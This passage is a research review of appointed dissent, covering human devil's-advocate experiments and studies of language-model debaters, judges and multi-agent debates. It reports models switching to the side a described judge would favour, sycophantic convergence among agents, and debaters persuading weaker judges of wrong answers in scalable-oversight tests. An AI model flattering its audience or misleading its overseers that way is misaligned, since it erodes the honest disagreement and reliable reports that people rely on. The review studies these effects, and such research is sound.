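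Two experiments have tested appointed dissent on hidden profiles, and their results conflict. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with one member appointed as devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, explains that the task was a murder mystery developed by Stasser, in which groups can identify the culprit and clear the other suspects by putting the clues together. The researchers asked the advocates to question assumptions, probe the other members' reasoning and encourage them to think differently, but didn't observe what the advocates did. Roberto adds that in his other research, advocates were more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ones. Groups with an advocate also had more personal friction, which Waddell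 and colleagues think could make a good decision harder to carry out.

Greitemeyer and colleagues got a less encouraging result with a more elaborate procedure. Their 28 groups of three students chose between three options, such as apartments or job applicants, in four successive tasks, the first three of which were hidden profiles. In half of the groups, each member had to argue for one option for three minutes, whatever they thought of it. The roles then rotated until everyone had argued for every option, so the best option always had an advocate.

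The procedure improved the discussion. Groups with advocates mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38% in free discussion, and 49% by the fourth task. But their decisions were not significantly better. Across both conditions, groups solved only 7% of the hidden profiles, while guessing would have solved a third. When at least two members started with the same preference, the group chose that option in 74 of 81 cases. No group found the correct answer unless at least one member had preferred it at the start.

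In the pilot study, by contrast, 26% of divided groups did so. The obvious explanation is that the advocates were only pretending. In most groups with an advocate, every member privately preferred the same wrong option, and arguing for another one for three minutes didn't change this. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had found in 2003 that people can keep a preference even when they have all the facts. They gave people one member's share of the facts, then a transcript of an imaginary discussion that included all the facts. Most people kept their first, wrong choice and rated facts that supported it as more credible and more important. People who had no initial preference mostly chose correctly from the same transcript. In a truly divided group, a fact that counts against one member's favorite may support another's, so someone usually has a reason to take it seriously.

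The comparison is imperfect, though. The hidden profiles were harder in the rotating-advocate experiment, where each member saw six good facts and two bad ones about the wrong option, compared with four and two in the pilot study. Waddell and colleagues also suspect that an advocate helps less as profiles get harder. And with 28 groups, Greitemeyer and colleagues had only about a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement, so their result is weak evidence that advocates make no difference. Settling the question would require giving the same hidden profile to groups with a real dissenter, groups with an appointed one and groups with neither.

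### Real disagreement and an advocate together

A group can have both real and appointed dissent, though most of this research treats them as alternatives. In a 2009 experiment, Greitemeyer and colleagues studied escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a losing course of action or putting more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two options. The researchers used these preferences to form like-minded and divided groups of three, and gave some groups of each kind a devil's advocate. The groups then made a series of decisions.

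The combination of a divided group and a devil's advocate reduced escalation. The 2002 study's ranking of real disagreement above an advocate therefore doesn't carry over to this task.

Kerschreiter's experiments suggest a possible reason. Groups prepared for counterarguments only when they had some doubt and also expected to face an opponent. A real disagreement could create the doubt, and an advocate could serve as the opponent. Alternatively, a lone dissenter might give in after a few rounds, whereas an advocate's job is to keep the question open. The design can't distinguish between these explanations.

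Less escalation is not always better, because finishing a losing project sometimes loses less money than abandoning it. Suppose a company has spent $8 million on a project that needs another $2 million and will then bring in $3 million. The company should finish the project, because it would lose $7 million in total by finishing and $8 million by stopping.

### Language models as the advocate

With an AI as devil's advocate, no group member has to take on that unpopular role. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the advocate, an OpenAI model that is weak by the standards of late 2026. Twelve groups of four Korean participants discussed two workplace decisions by text chat, with the model present for one of the two. Three members of each group were "seniors", who believed they could award or withhold part of the pay of the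 fourth, the "junior". Nobody told the junior to disagree, but the seniors' instructions stressed stability and the junior's stressed bold results, so they usually preferred different options.

About every eight messages, the model summarized the emerging view and gently questioned it. Participants were more satisfied when the AI advocate was present. On a seven-point scale, their rating of the process rose from 5.1 to 5.6 and their rating of the outcome from 5.3 to 5.9. The juniors' sense that it was safe to speak up didn't change significantly.

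Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, used the same setup with 96 people in 24 groups and added a second version of the system in which the junior could also send the model private messages. The model reworded these messages and posted them as its own among its usual counterarguments, without the seniors' knowledge. This was meant to let juniors disagree without anyone finding out that a member of the group disagreed.

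Letting the AI relay juniors' messages backfired. Juniors rated the process 2.9 on average with the relay, compared with 3.8 without AI and 4.9 with the ordinary AI advocate. The relay was meant to protect them, but they felt less safe with it than without any AI (3.2 against 4.3). Several had expected the AI to get their opinions taken more seriously, but saw the seniors pass over them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

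In both this experiment and Nemeth's, listeners seem to have responded to where they thought the objection came from. Nemeth's seemingly sincere dissenters were following a script, and listeners took them seriously. The juniors' relayed objections were their own, but they reached the seniors as the output of a machine assigned to object, and at least some seniors discounted them. They may have done so because a machine wrote the messages or because objecting was its job, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Showing some seniors the same messages with the junior's name on them would help.

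These numbers come from only 12 juniors for each version of the system. The 2025 and 2026 papers report the same mean (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) for juniors' sense of safety with the AI advocate, so the 2026 paper probably reuses the 2025 groups. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence for the ordinary advocate.

Neither experiment measured accuracy, since the decisions had no right answer. Participants were happier with an AI advocate, but in the 2026 paper final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time, and one junior complained that the AI changed neither the pressure on juniors nor the seniors' opinions. People may have enjoyed a livelier discussion and then done what they would have done anyway. The experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which an AI advocate could improve teams' predictions about risk, is better evidence that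 such a system can make decisions more accurate. A newer model would presumably find better objections than GPT-4o did, but that won't help if the people with power ignore them.

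## AI debaters defending chosen and assigned positions

Nemeth's dissenters followed a script, so the experiments couldn't show whether people argue better for a view they hold. This is easier to test with language models, because researchers can ask a model for its view and then have it argue both sides. Carro, Mester and colleagues did this with four models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025).

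Carro and colleagues used a different kind of debate from the one Du and colleagues introduced. Two models defend opposite answers for a fixed number of rounds, neither may concede, and a judge picks the winner. Researchers proposed this format in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Earlier experiments treated whichever debater had the wrong answer as the liar. Carro and colleagues point out that a debater that believes its wrong answer isn't lying, and may argue as effectively as an opponent defending the truth.

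### Measuring belief by repeated answers

The team started with 300 questions that have no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, you are a scientist who realizes that the military will probably use your invention for mass destruction, and you have to decide whether to keep working on it. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each had to take a clear stance in at most 50 words. The researchers then did the following:

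1. They asked each model every question five times and counted its most common answer as its belief.
2. They reworded the question and checked whether the answer stayed the same.
3. They dropped the question if any of the four models was inconsistent.

This left 145 questions. As a further check, the researchers asked each question six times and calculated the entropy of the answers, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where the *p* values are the shares of answers that chose one side, chose the other, or refused to choose. Entropy is 0 if all six answers agree and 0.45 if one differs from the rest. Average entropy ranged from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for o3, so each model's answers varied on fewer than 5% of the questions.

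That is good evidence that the models have stable answers, but weaker evidence that they believe them, and Carro and colleagues call their method relatively weak. Nobody argued with the models during the test. *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) reports that models' stated positions change significantly when the prompt includes an argument for or against the claim, much as Nogueira and colleagues found. The test prompt also ruled out neutral answers, so a model without a view had to produce one. A model could also give the same insincere answer every time, and researchers could detect this only by examining its internals.

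The filtering probably also favored questions with an obvious answer, which affects how to interpret the later results. The remaining questions include whether a student should search the internet for answers during an online exam, and whether to make fun of someone's height when they can't reach a top shelf.

### Choosing the side the judge prefers

Before a debate, one model chose which side to defend. The prompt gave the model the goal of convincing the judge, and described a judge who would probably disagree with the model's belief. For example, if a model had put duty above retribution, the prompt described a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice.

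All four models often abandoned their earlier position and took the side this judge would like. They rarely switched when the prompt didn't describe the judge, and the difference was significant (*p* < 0.0001). The same thing happened in consultancy, where a single model argues its case and answers the judge's questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, and the two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent.

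A position that a model chooses isn't necessarily authentic, since these models would have defended something else if the prompt had described a different judge. It is debatable whether this is sycophancy, because the prompt told them to win, and picking the side the judge already favors is a sensible way to do that. Either way, anyone who wants a model's real disagreement should presumably ask for its view before saying who will read it.

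### Did belief make the models more persuasive?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged all of these contests. It was instructed to be objective and didn't play the character that the debaters had read about. Every pair of models debated every question, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In the main version both debaters wrote at the same time, because the judge tended to favor whoever spoke second when they took turns.

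The researchers summarized the results with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater rated *E*₁ should beat one rated *E*₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The overall ratings were 111 for o3, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Under the rating formula, o3 should beat Gemini about 76% of the time, and it won 80%. The researchers then rated each model as two separate players, one defending positions it believed and one defending positions it didn't. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed.

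The consultancy test also separated belief from choice. Each consultant argued for the side it had selected and, in another session, for the opposite side, which gives four combinations:

| | Side matches the model's belief | Side contradicts the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Model selected the side | It defends its own view | It takes the side it expects the judge to like |
| Researchers assigned the side | It has to argue a view it already holds | It has to argue against its own view |

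Consultants won more often in the left-hand column, whether or not they had chosen the side. This effect was strongest for o3 and weaker for GPT-4o and Gemini. The effect of choosing is harder to isolate because a model that chose the side it believed was assigned the side it didn't believe, and vice versa. The two cells in each column therefore contain different questions, and the questions on which a model chose the side it believed may have been unusual.

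A more serious problem with the left-hand column is that the believed side may have been easier to defend. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to pick the same side of a question whichever model argued for it, in 78% of consultancy verdicts and about 85% of debate verdicts. Suppose that all four debaters and the judge agree that cheating is wrong. If the judge picks that side 85% of the time, debaters who argue for their belief win 85% of the time, even if belief has no effect on how well they argue. This alone would produce an Elo difference of about 300 points, more than the gap between o3 and Gemini. Having each model defend both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but doesn't remove this advantage.

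The judge's preferences probably don't fully explain the gap, since it differed between models. In debates where the models took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3 when both defended their beliefs, but fell behind because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. A better test would have two models defend the same position when only one of them believes it.

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) came closer to this by writing the belief into the prompt. In 46 cases about professional ethics, one copy of a model tried to talk another out of its position. The persuader always argued for the same side, but its prompt gave it a belief in that side, a belief in the opposite side or no belief. Llama 3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini were all more persuasive with a strong belief in their side than with a weak one. This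 can't be because one side was easier to argue. But a belief in a prompt is much like a persona, and telling a model to argue for something it "believes" to be false may give it conflicting instructions. It is also puzzling that Llama 3.3 was less persuasive in the control condition, with no stated belief, than with a weak belief in the opposite side.

Evidence from human listeners is less favorable to the idea that models argue more persuasively for positions they believe. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had spoken conversations with a model that argued either that feminism has not gone far enough or that it has gone too far. The second position seemed to fit the model's tendencies less well, and when arguing it, the model used less evidence, hedged more and changed the subject more often. Listeners noticed a difference in how much the model agreed with them, but didn't find it less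 persuasive when it argued the second position.

### Better arguments for the side that lost

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments without knowing who won. Both arguments in a pair came from the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (*p* < 0.0001 for each). It also judged them slightly more aggressive, picking them 46% of the time when asked which argument attacked less.

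The researchers suggest that this may resemble human lying, which takes more effort and can produce more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far the comparison with people holds. A simpler explanation is possible if the side the model believed was usually the more obvious one. A model defending cheating in an exam can't just appeal to honesty, so it has to find specific reasons and examples. It may then write the better argument and still lose because the judge thinks cheating is wrong. If so, both results come from the choice of questions and are weak evidence about sincerity.

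The ratings are mildly encouraging about using assigned dissent to correct sycophancy, because these models didn't seem to produce the superficial arguments that people sometimes do when assigned to dissent. However, an argument can be clear and relevant without being sound, and the model in *The AI's Poker Face* showed the opposite pattern, using less evidence when it argued for the less natural position.

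### Comparison with Nemeth's advocate who believed her position

A model that has to argue a view it already holds is in roughly the same position as Nemeth's advocate who believed what she had to argue. Taken at face value, the two experiments have opposite results. Nemeth's listeners were affected by whether the advocate had been asked to argue her position, but whether she believed it made no significant difference. The AI consultants won more often when they believed their position, whether it was assigned or selected.

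These results are compatible because the listeners knew different things. Nemeth's participants knew when the speaker had been asked to disagree, and because the script was fixed, this could affect them only by changing their opinion of the speaker. The AI judge didn't know what a debater believed or whether it had chosen its side, so belief could affect the verdict only through the arguments. The outcomes also differ, since Nemeth measured the ideas listeners came up with themselves, and a debater can persuade a judge without prompting any.

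The analogy is also limited because people may come to believe what they have to argue. The American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Featured Chart* describes a study by Schwardmann and colleagues (2022) of debating competitions that assign sides at random. Fifteen minutes into their preparation, debaters had become more convinced of factual claims that helped their side. An assigned human dissenter can therefore become a partly authentic one. Carro and colleagues measured the models' beliefs only before the debates, so it is unclear whether those beliefs shifted in a similar way.

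### Questions with right answers

Persuasiveness isn't accuracy, and moral dilemmas without agreed answers can't connect the two. But the connection is easy to work out for two copies of a model that argue opposite sides. If the model's belief is right with probability *c*, and the copy defending that belief wins with probability *w*, the judge is right with probability

*cw* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *w*).

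With *c* = 0.84 and *w* = 0.65, the judge is right 60% of the time. If the model is right on only 40% of questions, the same persuasive advantage lowers the judge's accuracy to 47%. So a persuasive advantage for sincere debaters helps the judge only if those debaters are usually right.

The 84% comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an older Google DeepMind paper that compared assigned positions with "open" ones, which the model supposedly chose. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and the four judges were equally strong or weaker. Gemini's own answer was right on 88% of questions about an article that the judge couldn't read, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

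The researchers assigned every position and then selected the runs in which the position matched the answer the model gave when asked directly, so no model chose a side during these contests. In the terms of the table above, the "open" consultants had assigned positions that they believed. Wrong answers that consultants believed fooled judges more often than assigned wrong answers in general. Sincerity could explain this, but Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a consultant gets wrong are just harder.

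Their open debates are more relevant to sycophancy, because a second copy of the model had to play devil's advocate against whatever answer the first one chose. The second copy usually argued for a wrong answer. Compared with open consultancy, adding this devil's advocate made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Overall, accuracy fell on the article questions. On the others, it stayed about the same with the strongest judge and fell with weaker ones. An advocate who always objects will tend to lower accuracy when the first model is usually right.

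An alternative is to let the critic choose whether to agree. In a February 2026 blog post, Elasky and Nakasako argued for letting all participants choose their positions, partly because nobody should want to train models to defend wrong answers deliberately. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) then tested such a critic on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a model proposed a solution and defended it, a second copy agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this procedure with the same one without the critic, using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

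| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

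The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions and the judge checked the critique. Neither condition held for the last two pairs. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one. When it had a critic, it seems to have summarized the critique instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

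Because this critic could agree, its objections were evidence of an error, which compulsory objections would not be. It mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and rarely invented objections, so a critic that is free to agree may sometimes agree too easily. Elasky and colleagues didn't include a critic that was told to object, so their results don't show that a free critic is better than an assigned one.

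Debate can also improve accuracy when the sides are assigned. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defend a true statement about a little-known technology while another copy defended a false one. If both copies held the same belief, one must have been arguing against it. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but stayed about the same with a single assigned consultant (51% before and 49% after). The gain is less impressive than it looks, because about half of the participants started with a mistaken view and guessing would have got 50%.

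Results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this last decline was not quite significant. It is therefore doubtful that the AI judge in the 2025 experiment reliably indicates what would persuade a person. The follow-up also didn't measure what the debaters believed, so it can't show whether the humans would have done better if both debaters had been sincere.

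## Agents prompted to disagree with each other

In the procedure of Du and colleagues, agents can give in to each other even when they are right, which debaters with fixed sides can't do. One easy remedy is a persona prompt that makes agents harder to sway, and another is to have different models debate. Yao and colleagues tried both in the same debates, using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, both weak models by the standards of late 2026. Two or three agents debated for five rounds on multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and MMLU Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge.

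### Measuring collapse and sycophancy

Yao and colleagues calculate the disagreement collapse rate from the questions on which the agents disagree at the start and at least one of them is right. The rate is the share of these questions on which at least one agent doesn't end with the right answer.

Suppose two agents start this way on 20 questions. At the end, both are right on 8, both give the same wrong answer on 5, and they still disagree on 7. The collapse rate is (5 + 7)/20 = 60%, although the agents agreed on a wrong answer only 5 times. Continued disagreement counts as collapse, so two agents that never changed their answers would have a collapse rate of 100%, even though defending the right answer throughout is the opposite of sycophancy.

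The sycophancy score is meant to measure the behavior directly. GPT-5-mini reads the debate and rates from 0 to 100 how much an agent's new answer echoes another agent's previous one without independent reasoning. The score is the average of these ratings over all rounds and other agents, so an agent debating one other agent and rated 20, 40 and 90 in three rounds would score 50. On CommonsenseQA, the score correlated strongly (*r* = 0.90) with how often agents abandoned a right answer during a disagreement. However, the correlation is across types of debate, and a grader could easily mistake confusion for sycophancy.

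Agents also change their answers without any pressure. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer MMLU Pro questions and examined the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. When each copy reconsidered its answer alone, only 3,277 of the 5,200 answers (63%) were stable. Some changes that look like giving in to a peer would therefore have happened anyway, and the collapse rate doesn't correct for this.

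### What the persona prompts did

Yao and colleagues wrote eight persona prompts, from level 1, the "troublemaker", to level 8, the "peacemaker". A peacemaker's main goal is to please the other agents, even if that makes it less accurate. In between, the prompts gradually put less weight on accuracy and more on agreeableness. An agent at level 4, for example, should aim for "reasonable accuracy" and respect the other agent's perspective.

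The troublemaker is prompted to put accuracy and honesty first, even if that means disagreeing, and not to change its views just to please others. Despite its name, it is never told to object, so it can agree with an answer it thinks is right. Its prompt is much like the instruction that reduced sycophancy toward users in the experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues. A troublemaker's disagreement is therefore closer to authentic dissent than a devil's advocate's is, and these results mostly concern agents that are allowed to disagree rather than ordered to.

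For pairs of agents on CommonsenseQA, the researchers tried every combination of the eight levels and no persona, which makes 45 combinations for two identical models and 81 for two different ones. Accuracy varied as follows:

| Pair | No persona prompts | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwens | 83.62% | 81.98% | 83.87% |
| Qwen and Llama | 81.00% | 78.95% | 82.06% |

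A single Qwen scored 85.50%, so no combination of personas made either pair as good as one agent working alone.

On the test's 1,221 questions, the best personas gained only 3 correct answers for the Qwen pair and 13 for the mixed pair. Some of that gain is probably luck, because these are the highest of many scores. Suppose two runs of the same debate differ in whether they get the right answer on 5% of questions. The best of 80 combinations would then beat the setting without personas by about 13 questions on average, even if the prompts had no effect.

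The harm from peacemakers is more credible because accuracy generally fell as agents became more sycophantic, and the Qwen pair did worst with two peacemakers. It seems hard to improve these debates much with a prompt, though it is easy to make them worse.

Replacing one Qwen with a Llama lowered the score by 2.6 points, which is more than any persona prompt raised it. Llama's ability doesn't explain the drop, since it scored 85.0% alone. Collapse doesn't explain it either, since the mixed pair's collapse rate was 80%, compared with 82% for two Qwens and 86% for two Llamas. The researchers also found that agents were generally less sycophantic when they debated a different model.

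This is likely because different models disagree more often to begin with. Suppose two Qwens start with one right and one wrong answer on 5% of questions, and a mixed pair does so on 12%. A collapse rate of 80% would then affect 4% of questions for the Qwens and about 10% for the mixed pair. Extra disagreement is only useful if the agents can resolve it correctly.

### Adding a third agent or a judge

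A vote can't settle a split between two agents, but a third agent can break the tie, and so can a judge. Yao and colleagues tried both, using Qwen as the judge and no persona prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Debaters | CommonsenseQA, no judge | CommonsenseQA, judge | MMLU Pro, no judge | MMLU Pro, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwens | 83.6 | 86.7 | 66.6 | 71.1 |
| Two Llamas | 83.7 | 85.3 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
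| Qwen and Llama | 81.0 | 86.5 | 65.8 | 72.3 |
| Three Qwens | 85.6 | 86.1 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Three Llamas | 84.5 | 85.4 | 65.2 | 66.3 |
| Two Qwens and a Llama | 85.9 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 74.2 |
| A Qwen and two Llamas | 84.9 | 86.4 | 70.4 | 72.3 |

With a judge, the Qwen–Llama pair gained 5.5 points on CommonsenseQA, nearly matching the Qwen pair, and overtook that pair on MMLU Pro. Two Qwens and a Llama also outscored three Qwens in all four columns, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. This fits the idea that mixing models produces useful disagreement when there is a way to resolve it.

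The gains are small, though, and 1.4 points on MMLU Pro is 14 questions out of 1,000. Results also depended on which model was in the majority. A Qwen and two Llamas did worse than three Qwens in three of the four columns, presumably because Llama is weaker on MMLU Pro (62.9% alone, against 66.5%). The judge also complicates the comparison because it adds Qwen's opinion to every debate. The judge's persona hardly mattered. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy with a Llama and one or two Qwens stayed at about 86–87% however sycophantic the judge was.

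### Should a debate mix troublemakers and peacemakers?

Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers and troublemakers, arguing that a group needs some tension and some willingness to change positions. Their results only partly support this. The Qwen–Llama pair was most accurate on CommonsenseQA with two troublemakers. The three-agent debates fit the advice better, since the best combination for two Qwens and a Llama included a peacemaker and troublemakers. But three agents allow hundreds of combinations, so luck has even more influence on which one comes out best.

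Mixed roles might also look better than they are. Suppose two equally good agents disagree, one of them is right, and neither can recognize the better argument. If both are stubborn, they never agree, so the collapse rate is 100%, and picking one of their answers at random is right half the time. If one is stubborn and the other always gives in, they agree on the stubborn agent's answer, which is also right half the time, so the collapse rate falls to 50% with no change in accuracy.

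A peacemaker improves accuracy only if the agent that gives in is usually the one that is wrong. That could happen if the weaker model gives in, so Llama has some reason to defer to Qwen on MMLU Pro. It has almost no reason to do so on CommonsenseQA, where the two are about equally good. In the three-agent debates on CommonsenseQA, accuracy was generally higher when Llama was less sycophantic.

### Stated disagreement and changed answers

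*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* tested newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B, Thinking Machines' Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. Agents answered 50 survey questions about politics and society, then replied to each other's arguments. At each turn, an agent had a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile instruction to stress-test positions and not agree without a substantive reason, or no instruction about tone.

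Tone had a large effect on how much agents said they agreed. Depending on the group, they strongly agreed in 71–96% of friendly replies but only 10–19% of hostile ones. Without any instruction about tone, agents in two-agent debates leaned towards disagreement in 21% of replies if the models came from different developers and 12% if they were copies of the same model. In both cases, agents changed their answers in only 4–5% of turns.

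In a follow-up experiment with mixed pairs, one agent received a private instruction to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent disagreed in return in 76% of cases, compared with 26% in the original debates. It changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates.

The 6.4% isn't a rate for authentic dissent, because the other agent usually wasn't objecting in those original debates. The paper's breakdown by level of agreement shows that when one agent in a mixed pair objected without being told to, the other changed its answer in about 20 of 176 turns, or 11%. So unforced objections may be somewhat more persuasive than forced ones. The evidence is weak, because the difference could easily be chance, some of the unforced objections came under the hostile tone, and agents free to choose probably object when they have a better argument. The questions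 also had no right answers, so changing an answer wasn't necessarily an improvement.

The paper suggests that because the agents all had the same information, they rarely changed their answers. In one debate, an agent changed its answer after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first agent hadn't considered. Agents with different documents or tools would presumably raise such points more often, whatever their tone.

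Giving agents different values in a prompt doesn't seem to have the same effect. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes 60 group discussions in which models had personas based on clusters of real people's survey responses. The personas raised a measure of initial diversity from about 7.5 to 27.7, above the human level of about 18.8, but didn't significantly improve the quality of deliberation. Agents came to agree more about the relevant considerations but not about what to do, whereas human groups show the reverse pattern. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers rarely test persona diversity separately, so it's hard to know which kinds help.

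### When the facts contradict a role

A persona prompt works only while the agent follows it, and an agent may stop because the facts contradict its role. In *When Roles Fail*, the charitable and critical advocates both saw a fact-check of each political statement and rated the statement's factual quality. As the charitable advocate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to its role in 100% of assessments where it rated the statement as accurate, 51% where it gave a neutral rating, and 0% where it rated the statement as distorted. Mistral Large kept to the role more often overall (67% against 39%). When it failed, it tended to become neutral, while Claude tended to become critical.

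The critical advocate, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed the opposite pattern. It was critical in all 22 assessments with the lowest factual rating and in 78% of the 72 with the next lowest, but in none of the 54 where it rated the statement as accurate. The facts supported criticism in that 78%, although the paper's discussion describes the critic as keeping to its role in spite of them. Accepting that description gave a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.3 for this critic's objections, which is much too low. If its ratings were right, it objected to most inaccurate statements and no accurate ones, so its objections were strong evidence of an error.

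The critic's disagreement depends on its own assessment and not just on its instructions. This may be an advantage for correcting sycophancy, though it is a failure for someone who wants every viewpoint represented.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The advocates rated the statements themselves, so their ratings would naturally match their arguments. The original charitable prompt also said that fact-checks take priority over the role, and the revised prompt seems to have kept this rule, so some advocates that abandoned their roles were just following instructions. Mistral Large classified all the assessments, including its own.

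### Roles that fade during a conversation

Agents can also lose a role gradually. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li et al. found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, talked to each other. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they proposed that the original instruction has less influence as the conversation grows. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models given a persona gradually revert to their default behaviour, though less in conversations about the persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in more recent models too, across 23 frontier models and configurations in long coding sessions, although it studied their usual manner, not an assigned role.

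Most debates are too short for slow fading to be the main problem, but agents can give in within a few rounds. Yao and colleagues found that agents were typically least sycophantic in the first round and then became less willing to defend correct answers. The researchers advise stopping after two or three rounds.

Telling agents to stand firm may not help. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo national identities and had groups of five discuss international relations. They told some groups to collaborate and others to debate, stand firm in their beliefs and keep their personas. Agents claimed the wrong nationality in 3.12% of messages in debates and 0.26% in collaborations. After debates, 15.6% of the opinions agents gave in private were ones that nobody had expressed before or during the discussion, compared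 with 8.9% after collaborations. Claiming the wrong nationality is clearly an error, but new opinions aren't necessarily, since discussion is supposed to produce new ideas. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weak model, and newer ones would presumably make that error less often.

Some agents don't take up the adversarial role they are assigned. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) had agents draft constitutions and assigned one of them, the "Hegemon", to be an adversary. In two model families, Mistral and Elephant, the Hegemon agreed with the other agents during the debate. The paper recommends checking that personas stay consistent, which seems sensible, because otherwise researchers may conclude that dissent doesn't work when no agent actually dissented. In this study, the debate had no measurable effect in those two families or in the ones where the Hegemon did act as an adversary.

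### Trading agents that converged anyway

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), agents with different specialties, such as the wider economy, company value and risk, chose a portfolio of shares together. Most of the agents were copies of GPT-5-mini. In a five-round debate, four agents initially proposed keeping 10–50% of the money in cash, but by the end they all proposed 55–61%. Even prompts that aggressively discouraged convergence didn't prevent it, and diversity dropped most at the first revision.

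Huang and colleagues call this sycophantic convergence, but some of it may have been reasonable, because agents that hear each other's evidence should come to agree more. The researchers also note that holding cash is hard to argue against because it is safe, even if it isn't the most profitable choice.

They then tried to preserve disagreement in shorter debates between two agents. If the two portfolios became too similar after a revision, the program made the agents revise again with an extra instruction. Gentle reminders had no measurable effect, but a strict rule that limited changes to 10% of the portfolio raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14 across 35 market scenarios (*p* = 0.028). This gain may not be reliable, because they tested many variants and it fell to 0.04 when they added a third agent (*p* = 0.53).

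The rule kept the agents' final portfolios close to the ones they had chosen before reading each other's, which is also what happens when agents vote without debating. If the gain is real, it probably came from this rather than from better arguments.

### Rewriting the question

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, took a different approach and changed the question instead of the agents' personas. In preliminary debates between pairs of Llama, Mistral or GPT-4o models, agents copied or swapped answers without independent reasoning in 21–48% of interactions, depending on the models and the task. The researchers then built a system, ConsensAgent, that works like this:

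1. The agents answer separately and begin a debate.
2. The program looks for signs of trouble, such as most agents repeating their answers without reaching agreement, swapping answers, or copying both an answer and its explanation.
3. If it finds one, a specially trained copy of GPT-4o rewrites the question, and the agents continue with the new version.
4. If they still don't agree, the program chooses an answer using the agents' stated confidence and how consistently they kept to it.

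ConsensAgent reduced sycophancy by 7–30% and was more accurate than ordinary debate. With a mix of GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral, it got 62% right on puzzles about family relationships and 80% on listing books that meet certain criteria. Without the rewriting, the same system scored 42% and 63%.

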